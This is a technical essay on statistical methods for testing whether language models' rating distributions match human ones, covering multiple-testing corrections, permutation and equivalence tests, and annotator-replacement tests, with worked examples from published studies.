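Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, chose their statistical tests by the type of answer. They gave 30 everyday tasks, such as choosing a flight or tipping at a restaurant, to 100 people and 100 times to each of six models from 2024 or earlier. For the 22 tasks with categorical answers, they used Fisher's test because many counts were below five. For the eight with numerical answers, they compared people with each model using the Mann-Whitney test. On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from people after correction for multiple testing.

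The Mann-Whitney test compares how often one side's tip is higher than the other's, not the mean tips. In the tipping task, people tipped 19.1% on average and Google's Gemini 1.5 tipped 18.9%, yet the difference between their distributions was significant. A few very low or very high tips can change a mean a great deal, but they hardly affect how often one side tips more.

### Shuffling the scale instead of the ratings

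Some studies use "permutation test" for a procedure with a different null hypothesis. In *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked how strong a tug-of-war player has to be for a sentence such as "Jack is very strong" to be true. For each of 36 sentences, 29 or 30 people set a threshold on a scale from 0 to 100, which the researchers divided into steps of ten. They took the model's distribution over the same eleven values from its log-probabilities and calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between it and the human distribution.

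To get a p-value, they shuffled the probabilities among the eleven scale points 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled distributions were closer than the real ones. They called a small p-value "significant similarity". In the first set of sentences, they found significant similarity for every sentence without a negation and for half of those with one. When the sentences described how weak Jack was, they found it only for the control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength".

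A permutation test of equality shuffles *ratings* between people and the model, and a small p-value is evidence that the two distributions differ. Lipkin and colleagues instead shuffled *probabilities* between scale points to test the null hypothesis that the two distributions are unrelated. Their small p-value is evidence that the model puts its high probabilities in roughly the same places on the scale as people do. It shows that the model does better than a random arrangement of the same probabilities, which is a much weaker claim than that it matches people.

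Suppose the human shares for ratings 1 to 5 are 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40%, and the model's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90%. Half of the model's probability would have to move to match the human shares. But both sets of shares rise from 1 to 5, so of the 120 possible orderings of the model's shares, the actual one is closest to the human shares. The p-value is therefore 1/120, or 0.008, and the model counts as significantly similar (own calculation). The p-value would be the same with thirty people or thirty thousand, because the procedure uses only the shares. With thirty thousand, a test of equality would clearly reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal.

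The procedure can also miss a perfect match. If people and the model both spread their ratings evenly over the scale, shuffling changes nothing, so every shuffled pair is as close as the real one. A permutation test normally counts these ties, so the p-value is 1 even though the model's distribution matches the human one exactly.

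## What happens when hundreds of items are tested with Holm-Bonferroni correction?

Even if a model matches people on every item, a valid test at the 5% level will wrongly reject it on up to one item in twenty on average, or about 40 of the 798 adjective-noun phrases. With 96 independent tests, the chance of no false rejection is below 1% (own calculation). Ratings on a short scale usually produce fewer false rejections, because the p-values can take only certain values. If people and the model both spread their ratings evenly over five options, the textbook KS test on twelve ratings from each would reject about ten of the 798 phrases.

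Whether these errors matter depends on how the researcher uses the rejections. Hong and colleagues tested each of their 498 questions at the 5% level, described no correction, and used the share of rejections as a misalignment score for each group of respondents. A perfect model would score up to about 0.05 on that measure. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored at least 0.75, so about 25 false rejections can't explain the result. False rejections matter more when the researcher lists the items on which a model differs from people, because each entry is a separate claim.

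### Holm's procedure

Testing hundreds of items usually calls for a limit on the *familywise error rate*, the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. The *Bonferroni correction* does this by comparing every p-value with α/T, where T is the number of tests and α is the chosen limit, usually 0.05. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that most of these comparisons are stricter than necessary. His procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/T, the second with α/(T − 1), the third with α/(T − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and rejects only the hypotheses before that point.

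Take five invented p-values, with α = 0.05. The last column belongs to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits a different error rate (own calculation).

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
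| Rejections | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Holm's procedure stops at 0.02, which is above 0.0167. Software often reports *adjusted* p-values, which can be compared directly with 0.05. For Holm's procedure, it multiplies the smallest p-value by T, the next by T − 1 and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match it. Here the adjusted values are 0.02, 0.044, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.2.

Holm proved that the procedure has a probability of at most α of rejecting any true null hypothesis. Suppose m₀ of the T null hypotheses are true. Each of their p-values is at or below α/m₀ with probability at most α/m₀, so the probability that at least one of them is that low is at most α. Otherwise, all the true hypotheses have p-values above α/m₀. At most T − m₀ false hypotheses can come before the first true one in the sorted list, so the threshold at that point is at most α/m₀. The procedure therefore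 stops there or earlier and rejects no true hypothesis.

The proof adds probabilities rather than multiplying them, so it doesn't require the tests to be independent. This is useful for human ratings, because the same person usually rates many items. Someone who answers "definitely yes" to everything shifts all of those items in the same direction. Holm gives larger thresholds for independent tests, but with 798 tests the first one rises only from 0.0000627 to 0.0000643 (own calculation).

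The advantage of Holm's procedure over Bonferroni depends on how many null hypotheses are clearly false. Holm gives an example with ten tests, in which four null hypotheses are true, four are badly wrong and two are moderately wrong. The probability of rejecting both moderately wrong ones is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's procedure. The gain comes from the four easy rejections, which leave fewer hypotheses to correct for and so loosen the threshold for the rest. When few items have p-values small enough to pass, the thresholds barely loosen and the two methods give nearly the same results.

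### The phrases that differed, and the phrases that didn't

Ross and colleagues applied Holm's procedure to KS tests in a study of whether people could be judging unfamiliar phrases such as "counterfeit scarf" by analogy to familiar ones such as "counterfeit watch". One set of tests compared the human ratings with the predictions of their analogy program.

The program's predictions differed significantly from the human ratings for 10 phrases, 3 of which never occur in the C4 collection of web text. For the 279 phrases in its training set, the program had returned the stored ratings. When the researchers made it predict those phrases by analogy too, the number of significant differences rose to 20. They plotted six of the original 10, and in each one the program's ratings were nearer to "definitely yes" than people's. They conclude that analogy works for most phrases but doesn't fully explain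 the ratings.

They also ran the tests on the 96 phrases that a new group of people had rated when told to reason by analogy. The new ratings did not differ significantly from the original ones for any of the 96 phrases.

Ross and colleagues call the count of differing predictions "a conservative estimate" because each phrase has only twelve human ratings. They also write that the sample is too small to conclude that the distributions for the 96 phrases are the same. They plotted the six phrases with the highest JSD, including "homemade money" and "homemade currency", instead of relying on the tests.

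After correction, the tests could detect only very large differences. With 798 tests, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/798, or 0.000063. In a standard two-sample test with twelve ratings on each side, a D of 10/12 has a p-value of 0.00020, so D must be at least 11/12 to pass. This would happen, for example, if all twelve people answered "unsure" or lower while eleven of the program's twelve ratings were "probably yes" or higher. With 96 tests, the first threshold is 0.00052, and D must be at least 10/12 (own calculation).

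The Holm-Bonferroni threshold rises very slowly as phrases are rejected. With 798 phrases, it is only 0.000064 after 20 rejections. A D of 10/12 would pass only after 554 other phrases had been rejected (own calculation).

Significant differences were even harder to detect for the 96 phrases, because people often found no analogy, which leaves about seven new ratings per phrase. With twelve ratings against seven, D again has to be at least 11/12, so at least eleven of the original twelve ratings must lie on one side of all seven new ones. With twelve against four, even complete separation gives a p-value of 0.0011, which is too high for the phrase to pass at the first step (own calculation). Nobody found an analogy for "fake impression", so it could not be tested.

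### What the paper leaves open

Ross and colleagues don't state whether they used the one-sample or the two-sample KS test, and the choice matters a lot for the program's predictions. Suppose the program predicts that 10% of ratings are "unsure" or lower, but ten of the twelve people give such a rating. The one-sample test treats the prediction as exact, so D is 0.73. This is above the threshold of about 0.62 for 798 phrases, so the phrase counts as different. The two-sample test compares the people's ratings with twelve ratings in the predicted proportions, of which about one is "unsure" or lower. D is then 9/12, with a textbook p-value of 0.0015, and the phrase doesn't count as different (own calculation).

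The form of the test also affects whether the count is conservative. Ties make the textbook p-values too large, but software for continuous distributions can overstate D, which would make rejections too common. A reader can't rule this out without knowing the form of the test and the software used.

It is also unclear how many tests entered the correction. The program returns the stored ratings for its 279 training phrases, so those match exactly by construction and their tests can't reject. Including them gives 798 tests, and leaving them out gives 519. The choice makes no difference under the textbook two-sample test, where D has to reach 11/12 either way, but it can under an exact permutation test. If all of the program's ratings are 5 and ten of the twelve people choose a lower rating, the exact p-value is 0.0000673. This is slightly above the first threshold for 798 tests but below the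 one for 519, which is 0.0000963 (own calculation).

If all 798 phrases entered both corrections, the rise from 10 to 20 rejections must come almost entirely from the 279 training phrases, because the predictions for the other 519 are the same in both versions. The rejection rate would then be about 2% for new phrases and 4% for training phrases (own calculation), which is no sign that the program does better on the training phrases. There are too few rejections to conclude more.

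### The smallest gap that counts

The table shows the smallest significant D for other sample sizes, based on the large-sample formula for the two-sample KS test. It assumes equal numbers of model answers and human ratings (own calculation).

| Ratings on each side | One test at 5% | Holm's first step, 96 items | Holm's first step, 798 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
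| 100 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The formula is slightly off for twelve ratings, where the exact count allows a D of 11/12, or 0.917, in the last column. If the model's distribution is known exactly, every value falls by a factor of √2, for example from 0.93 to 0.66. The table gives observed gaps. When the true gap equals the value in the table, the observed gap will often be smaller, so a study can reliably detect only larger true gaps.

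Most of the difficulty comes from the small samples. Correcting for 798 tests multiplies the required gap by 1.68, which a study can offset by collecting 2.8 times as many ratings, or 34 per item instead of 12 (own calculation). The required gap grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of tests, T, so going from 96 items to 798 raises it much less than going from one to 96. But with twelve ratings, even an uncorrected test needs a gap above one half, and the largest possible gap is 1.

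### Which tests belong together

T, the number of tests corrected together, depends partly on how researchers group them. If a study compares seven models with people on 798 phrases and treats all 5,586 tests as one family, then with twelve ratings on each side only a D of 1 passes (own calculation). Studies often correct within smaller groups. Lipkin and colleagues corrected separately within each of their two experiments. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether models' preferences are coherent, corrects for each model separately, across all series of questions. Correcting this way limits the probability of a false positive within each experiment or model, but the probability of at least one somewhere in the paper is higher.

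Excluding a test from the correction requires a reason related to the test itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares models with people in 14 Mann-Whitney tests and applies Holm's correction to 12 of them. It reports the other two, for items on which Claude gave the same answer every time, without correction. Disclosing this is good practice, but a test can still reject the null hypothesis when only people's answers vary. Both tests did reject it, so they belonged in the count. Including them would not change the conclusion, because all 14 p-values were below 0.001 and would remain below 0.014 even if multiplied by 14 (own calculation).

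A stricter correction produces fewer rejections, which can make the model look more or less human depending on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that people and the model have the same distribution, fewer rejections make the model look more human. In Lipkin and colleagues' tests, a rejection means "significant similarity", so fewer rejections make the model look less human.

### Allowing a share of false rejections

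Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often don't need to avoid every error. If a treatment beats the standard on many measures, the overall conclusion can hold even if one rejection is false. They proposed limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of rejections that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no rejections.

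Their procedure also sorts the p-values. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/T, and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. In the example of five p-values, the fourth smallest, 0.03, is below 4 × 0.05/5 = 0.04, so the procedure rejects four hypotheses. They illustrate it with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Nine of the p-values were below 0.05. Bonferroni rejects three hypotheses, and the new procedure rejects those three and a fourth, the one for the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095).

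If every null hypothesis is true, the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate, so a procedure that controls the false discovery rate still protects against finding differences where there are none. If some null hypotheses are false, the procedure is less strict than Holm-Bonferroni, and the gain in power grows with the number that are false. With 798 phrases and twelve ratings on each side, the two procedures begin to count smaller gaps as significant at very different points (own calculation, textbook p-values).

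| Gap D | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg accepts it once this many phrases have a gap at least as large | Holm accepts it after this many other rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/12 | 0.00020 | 4 | 554 |
| 9/12 | 0.0015 | 24 | 765 |
| 8/12 | 0.0079 | 126 | 792 |

The drawback of controlling the false discovery rate is that the researcher can no longer vouch for each rejection separately. The 5% limit applies to the share of false rejections averaged over repeated studies, including those that reject nothing, but it is easy to misread as a limit for a single study. *Incoherent Values?* explains that if the procedure declares k results significant at the 5% level, no more than about 5% of those k are expected to be false. Benjamini and Hochberg show that no procedure can guarantee this for the rejections in hand, because if all the null hypotheses are true, every rejection is false. Their proof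 that the procedure keeps the average within 5% also assumes independent tests, and tests that share raters are not independent.

Holm's procedure and Benjamini and Hochberg's both need valid p-values. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested several audit methods for finding pairs of identities, such as a caste and a class, that models treat differently from what each identity alone would predict. They built synthetic data sets with 738 pairs and planted effects in some of those pairs. Their own method, which limits the familywise error rate to 5%, found 84% of the planted effects.

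Rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale weakened this protection, because rounding creates small joint effects of its own. The method then raised a false flag in 20% of the data sets without planted effects, despite the limit of 5%. Testing the wrong null hypothesis produced far more false flags. In data sets of unrounded answers where no pair had a joint effect, a common criterion that tests whether identity has any effect at all flagged an average of 66 pairs, compared with 0.09 for Rahul and colleagues' method. Correcting for the number of tests cannot fix this, because the p-values are for the wrong hypothesis.

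The choice of correction matters less when effects are large. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tests whether models exaggerate how well demographics predict people's answers, and finds that they do, beyond chance, for nearly every combination of question and demographic group. For confidence in banks, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' answers and up to about 67% in a model's.

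### Not counting tests that can't reject

On a rating scale, some items can't produce a small p-value. In the running example, the smallest p-value that an exact test can return is 0.037. Such an item can never pass a threshold of 0.000063, so it can't cause a false rejection, and the correction doesn't need to count it. Tarone built a method on this idea in 1990, and *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017) describes and extends it.

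Tarone's method finds the smallest K such that at most K items could reach a p-value of α/K, then compares every p-value with α/K instead of α/T. Suppose 500 of 798 phrases have as much agreement as the running example, and the other 298 could all produce p-values below 0.0001. K is then 298, and the threshold rises from 0.000063 to 0.00017. The phrase that the model always rated 5 and ten of twelve people rated lower has an exact p-value of 0.0000673, so it now falls below the threshold (own calculation).

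The method should suit the adjective-noun data, since people nearly agree on most phrases with subsective adjectives, but it requires exact p-values. The textbook KS test doesn't account for ties, so with twelve ratings on each side, every phrase has the same smallest possible p-value and the method can't exclude any of them.

Tarone's original version can also reject a hypothesis at one significance level and fail to reject it at a more lenient one, because K changes with α. Hommel and Krummenauer fixed this and added a stepwise version like Holm's. Zhu and Guo use all the p-values that each test can return, not only the smallest. For an observed p-value, they add up the probabilities that each test would give a value at least that small if its null hypothesis were true. This sum is the adjusted p-value, and it is never larger than Bonferroni's. Their versions of Bonferroni and Holm control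 the familywise error rate under any dependence between the tests and reject everything that the corresponding Tarone methods reject. In their simulations, the advantage over Tarone's method was largest for the smallest samples.

These methods recover power that ordinary corrections waste on uninformative items. They can't make an informative item out of twelve ratings that nearly agree.

### One overall test, or fewer items

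A study can also begin with an *omnibus* test, a single test for any difference across a whole set of comparisons. For each of 30 everyday tasks, Arunasalam and colleagues first tested whether people and six models all had the same distribution of answers, using Holm's correction across the tasks. Where this test was significant, they compared the seven groups in pairs and corrected again. All 30 omnibus tests were significant (p < 0.001), so every task went on to pairwise comparisons. The samples, 100 people and 100 answers per model, were large enough to tolerate the loss of power from both corrections.

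An omnibus test across items can find differences too small to show up on any one item. If 100 of the 798 phrases have a D of 8/12 and none has a larger one, Holm's procedure rejects nothing. Neither does Benjamini-Hochberg, which would require 126 such phrases. Yet based on the textbook p-value, we would expect at most about six phrases to have a D that large if the model were right (own calculation). A test based on the number of phrases with a large D would easily detect a difference, provided it allowed for people who rated several phrases, but it would not identify which phrases are responsible.

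The remaining option is to test fewer items and to name them before collecting the data. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) preregisters five tests of how a model rates its own text. Three of the five are significant after Holm's correction, including the one for a tendency to rate too low. With five tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01, compared with 0.000063 with 798 tests.

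With twelve ratings on each side, five preregistered items still require a D of at least 8/12 at the first step, and even a single item requires 7/12. Testing fewer items helps much more if the saved ratings go to the remaining items. Twelve ratings for each of 798 phrases make 9,576 human ratings, enough for about 100 per phrase if the study tests only 96. With as many model answers per phrase, the required D falls from 0.93 to 0.29 (own calculation). The researcher then can't draw conclusions about the other 702 phrases, and has to choose the 96 without looking at the model's results on them.

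## What does a significant or a non-significant result show about the model?

If a test on one item is not significant, the model may match people on that item, or there may be too few ratings to detect a mismatch. If the test is significant, the model's rating distribution probably differs from the human one, but the difference may be too small to matter.

### Counting the items that don't differ

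The share of items on which a model does not differ significantly from people can be a misleading score. Suppose a study asks many yes-or-no questions, and 70% of the population would say yes to each. The model's probability of yes is known to be 50% on every question, which is 20 percentage points too low. The table shows how often an exact binomial test at the 5% level finds no significant difference for this model and for one whose probability of yes is 70% (own calculation).

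| People per question | Model wrong by 20 points | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% |
| 12 | 75% | 98% |
| 30 | 41% | 95% |
| 100 | 2% | 95% |

The first model would "match" people on 75% of questions in a study with twelve raters and on 2% in a study with 100, even though the model and the population are the same. With five raters it would match on every question, because even a unanimous answer has a p-value of 0.0625. Correcting for multiple tests also raises the percentage of matches. The share of non-significant items is therefore useless as a measure of human-likeness, and a null result on a small sample is not evidence of a match, as Ross and colleagues acknowledged for their 96 phrases.

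The share of *significant* items, which Hong and colleagues use as a misalignment score, also depends on sample size. The test has less power for a demographic group with fewer respondents, so the model would get a lower misalignment score for that group even if its errors were just as large.

### Large surveys, and the freedom to choose m

With thousands of respondents, the opposite error becomes more likely. The demographic groups in Gong and colleagues' survey have about 3,000 people each. If the model's distribution is known exactly, a KS test on a group this size rejects equality once D reaches 0.025, a gap of two and a half percentage points (own calculation). Hardly any model will match a population that closely, so with enough data the test rejects on nearly every item.

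Hong and colleagues found that distances lack a cut-off. A significance test supplies one, but it depends on the sample sizes, not on how much error would matter. Recruiting people is expensive, which limits n, but the researcher can set m, the number of model answers, to almost any value. The table gives the D needed for significance at the 5% level (own calculation, large-sample formula).

| Model answers m | 12 people | 3,000 people |
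|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3,000 | 0.39 | 0.035 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.39 | 0.025 |

With 3,000 respondents, whether a gap is significant depends largely on m, the number of model answers. An observed gap of 0.15 is not significant with 20 model answers but is highly significant with 3,000. A researcher could keep sampling until the model fails, or stop early so that it passes. With twelve respondents (n = 12), extra model answers soon barely lower the gap required for significance, because that gap depends on 1/n + 1/m, and 1/n makes up most of the sum.

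It is sensible to fix m in advance, large enough that 1/m is negligible next to 1/n. The result then depends on the human data, and the researcher can examine the size of the gap.

### A match inferred from twenty answers

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a non-significant KS test as evidence that GPT-4 answers as people do. They wrote 20 situations in which a person watches a robot, four in each of five settings. In one, a robot that could carry a block left or right picks it up and steps left. The question is whether an observer would find this plan "legible", meaning that it reveals the robot's goal. GPT-4 answered yes or no for all 20 situations, and 100 people, 20 per setting, answered for the four situations in their setting.

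D was 0.04 between people's answers and GPT-4's, and 0.3 between GPT-4's answers and the correct ones. Verma and colleagues accepted the null hypothesis for the first comparison because 0.04 is below the critical values they give for a sample size of 20, which are 0.294 at the 5% level and 0.356 at the 1% level. They concluded that GPT-4's answers are closer to people's answers than to the correct ones.

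These critical values evidently come from a table for the one-sample test, whose exact thresholds for 20 observations are 0.294 and 0.352. For two samples of 20, the large-sample thresholds are 0.43 and 0.51, and since D moves in steps of 0.05, it has to reach 0.45 or 0.55 (own calculation). By that standard, GPT-4 doesn't differ significantly from the correct answers either. The paper also reverses the two significance levels. A D of 0.3 lies between 0.294 and 0.356, so it is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

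The textbook thresholds are too strict for yes-or-no answers, because nearly all the answers are tied. If the shares of yes in two sets of 20 answers differ by 0.3, a permutation test gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.11, depending on the shares (own calculation).

The inference would still be unsound with the right table. With 20 answers on each side and about 70% of them yes, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 28 points (own calculation), so an observed gap of 4 points is compatible with a large true one. The test also appears to pool all the situations. On pooled yes-or-no answers, D is the difference in the overall share of yes. If people said yes to ten situations and GPT-4 said yes only to the other ten, D would be zero even though they disagreed on every situation.

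Verma and colleagues did not base their final conclusion on this test. They added a sentence to each prompt saying that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the correct answer. The 2023 version of GPT-4 got only one of the 20 situations right. In a video version of the block situation, 75% of people answered correctly when the robot was blurred. Verma and colleagues concluded that the model's apparent grasp of what observers think was an illusion.

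### Reversing the null hypothesis

A claim that a model matches people needs a test that puts the burden of proof on the claim. An *equivalence test* does this by swapping the hypotheses. The researcher chooses a distance d and a margin ε, the largest difference that would still be negligible, and tests

H₀: d(p, q) ≥ ε against H₁: d(p, q) < ε

A small p-value is now evidence that the two distributions are closer than ε. A study with too few ratings fails to reject the null hypothesis, so it can't support a claim that the distributions match.

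Most methods for rating shares compare one sample with a known distribution. Frey's, for example, uses the largest gap between cumulative shares, as the KS test does. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (Bastian, Dette and Koletzko, 2023) develops a method for two samples. It finds the pair of distributions exactly ε apart that best fits the data, then simulates new samples from that pair. It rejects the null hypothesis if the observed distance is smaller than 95% of the simulated ones.

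An ordinary bootstrap, which simulates from the observed shares instead, can fail for distances such as total variation. The absolute difference |p(k) − q(k)| is not differentiable at zero, so the usual theory does not apply when people and model give some rating equally often. The constrained method remains valid in that case, though it rejects slightly too rarely. Its validity is guaranteed only for large samples and only if no rating has a true share of zero.

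The researcher can also use a confidence interval, and claim equivalence at the 5% level if the upper 95% confidence limit for the distance is below ε. With twelve people and a known model distribution, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound gives an upper limit of D + 0.39, so even if the observed match is perfect, the researcher can't conclude that the true distance is below 0.39.

That bound is loose, but exact calculations for simple items don't give much tighter ones. If the model gives yes a probability of 50% and exactly six of twelve people say yes, the population share could still be 75%. If the model always answers 5 and all twelve people choose 5, up to 22% of the population could still prefer something else. A dozen raters therefore can't support a margin much tighter than 20 to 25 points on a single item. A margin of 10 points around a 50% share would require about 70 people even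 if they split exactly in half, and about 210 for an 80% chance of showing that a correct model is within the margin (own calculation).

The same interval also distinguishes cases that a test of equality does not. With 3,000 people and a D of 0.03, the gap is significant, but its upper limit is 0.055, so the model's ratings are equivalent to people's within a margin of 0.10. A D of 0.25 with twelve people is not significant, but its upper limit is 0.64, so the study has shown neither a difference nor a match.

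### Where the margin could come from

The conclusion now depends on the margin ε, which no formula can supply. Researchers can base it on the intended use. If a pollster would act differently on a shift of five points, ε should be below five points. They can also base it on the difference between two groups of people, on the argument that a model shouldn't have to be closer to people than they are to each other.

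He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, took the second approach. They measured agreement among raters with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They computed it for a group of people, replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini, and tested whether the average alpha stayed within a margin of the original. The margin was the difference in alpha between two human groups, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8.

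The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004), where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. It failed on the truthfulness of political statements (p = 0.155), although adding it barely changed alpha there either, from 0.098 for people alone to 0.100.

Noise in the margin may explain this failure. On the political statements, the margin averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten runs, so it was probably close to zero in some runs. A margin based on two small groups of people is itself an estimate. If the margin were instead a distance between two groups' distributions, sampling noise would make it too large unless the researcher first subtracted the noise floor.

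Another problem with the p-values is that they come from t-tests that treat each resample of the items as an observation. He and colleagues drew several hundred resamples, and that number is a setting in the program, like m. Increasing it should make a p-value more precise, but on the film ratings the p-values tended to fall as it increased. He and colleagues interpret this as greater stability, but it means that running more resamples can by itself produce a pass.

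### Could the model stand in for an annotator?

Many researchers need labels for a large data set and care less about the distribution of ratings than about whether a model could do an annotator's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items.

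The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time. On each item, it scores both the model and the left-out annotator by how well they agree with the remaining annotators. For categories the score is the share of the others who chose the same label, and for numerical ratings it is based on the squared distance from the others' ratings. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as the annotator, and ρ_human the share on which the annotator scores at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The null hypothesis is

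H₀: ρ_model ≤ ρ_human − ε

The margin ε allows the model to do slightly worse than an annotator because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for multiple tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators with the margin included. This is a *non-inferiority test*, a one-sided version of the equivalence test, so small samples make passing harder.

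They tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten data sets. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The verdicts depend heavily on the margin ε. Above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every data set, and below 0.05, nearly every model failed.

The test also requires each annotator to label many items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. Its successor, *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if Krippendorff's alpha for these mixed panels is reliably no more than a set margin below alpha for the all-human panels. The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), so it is 0.072 when human alpha is 0.28 but only 0.01 when human alpha is 0.90.

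Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. Counting the best of up to five prompting methods raises this to 95, though it also gives each model several chances to pass by luck. The task mattered most, with every model passing on restaurant star ratings and none on the persuasiveness of arguments.

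One image data set had known correct labels, which made it possible to check the test. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### Why a good annotator can be a poor match

Neither test measures whether a model reproduces disagreement, and a model can do better on both by removing it. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their test gives the majority label on every item, or the mean if the score uses squared distance.

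Suppose every item had the same twelve ratings as the running example, and the score is agreement on the label. A model that always answers 5 would have a ρ_model of 1, against a ρ_human of 0.58. A model that draws its answers at random from the human distribution would have about 0.72 against 0.70 (own calculation). The second model matches the human distribution exactly, but its lead over a typical annotator is much smaller than that of the model that always answers 5.

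Something similar happened with real ratings of whether summaries are consistent with their source. The majority of experts chose 5 for 89% of the summaries, so a model that always answers 5 would pass, as Calderon and colleagues note. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models in their study, passed on this aspect because its answers were similarly lopsided. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight and call for other methods when disagreement is part of the task.

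In 49 of the 71 passes that Omar and colleagues report, agreement was higher than among people alone. This helps someone who wants one reliable label per item, but for someone studying disagreement, it may mean that the model's answers vary less than people's. They therefore propose a variant of the test that also fails models that raise agreement too much, though it needs far more data. In simulations, a model exactly as noisy as the human annotators passed this variant only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. Models that were better than the annotators passed the standard version 88% of the time with 100 items.

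Even equal agreement would not show that the distributions are equal. In He and colleagues' study of political statements, GPT-4o mini kept to the middle of the scale and avoided labels such as "true" and "false", which people used. Its labels hardly changed alpha, but people agreed so little with each other that even random labels lowered it only from 0.098 to 0.090. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1.

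Pooling all annotators can also hide a mismatch between a model and some of them. On a data set about the safety of chatbot replies, four models passed the test against the whole pool, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in all 13 demographic groups. Omar and colleagues leave for future work a test of the model's full distribution of answers.

### Intervals and yes-or-no decisions

A study can report an estimate of the gap with a confidence interval instead of only calling the result significant or non-significant. In the running example, five of the twelve people and none of the model's twelve answers gave a rating below 5. The gap is 42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 68 (own calculation, Newcombe's method). The p-value of 0.037 indicates only that a gap of zero is hard to reconcile with the data. The interval also shows how large the gap could be, and readers can compare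 it with the margin that suits their purpose. Collecting more data narrows the interval but doesn't make the underlying gap larger.

Calderon and colleagues fairly reply that researchers sometimes need a yes-or-no answer, such as when they decide whether to hire annotators. A similarity score of 0.6 doesn't settle that decision, and without an agreed rule, researchers can call almost any score good enough.

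An interval can provide such a rule if the researcher fixes the margin before seeing the data. The model is acceptable if the whole interval lies within the margin and unacceptable if the whole interval lies outside it. With a margin of 10 points, the model in the running example is neither, because its interval starts at 9 and extends past 10. The difference is statistically significant, but twelve ratings on each side are too few to decide whether it is negligible.

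## How should items be combined, and how many raters does a study need?

A dozen ratings leave wide uncertainty about any one item, so most studies also report a single score for the whole set. Researchers can pool the ratings of all items and compare the human and model distributions, or compute a divergence for each item and average the results. The same model can look perfect under one method and completely wrong under the other.

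Suppose everyone answers yes to one question and no to another, and the model always gives the opposite answer. Over both questions together, half of the human answers and half of the model's answers are yes, so the pooled JSD is 0. On each question separately, the model never gives an answer that any person gave, so the average JSD is 1 bit, the maximum.

### What pooling hides and what averaging adds

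Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the human and model distributions of item i, and let p̄ and q̄ be their averages over all T items. Then

JSD(p̄, q̄) ≤ (1/T) · Σ JSD(pᵢ, qᵢ), summed over the items i

In the guessing game behind JSD, someone has to tell whether a rating came from a person or from the model. The pooled JSD is the information available to a guesser who sees only the rating, and the average per-item JSD is the information available to one who also knows the item. Knowing the item can't reduce this information on average, so the pooled JSD can't exceed the average per-item JSD. In the example, a yes by itself gives no information about its source, but a yes to the first question must have come from a person.

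The same inequality holds for total variation, the KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance. It can fail for the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence. For example, if people and the model always answer 1 on one item, but on a second item people always answer 2 and the model always answers 3, the average distance is 0.5 and the pooled distance is 0.71 (own calculation, base 2).

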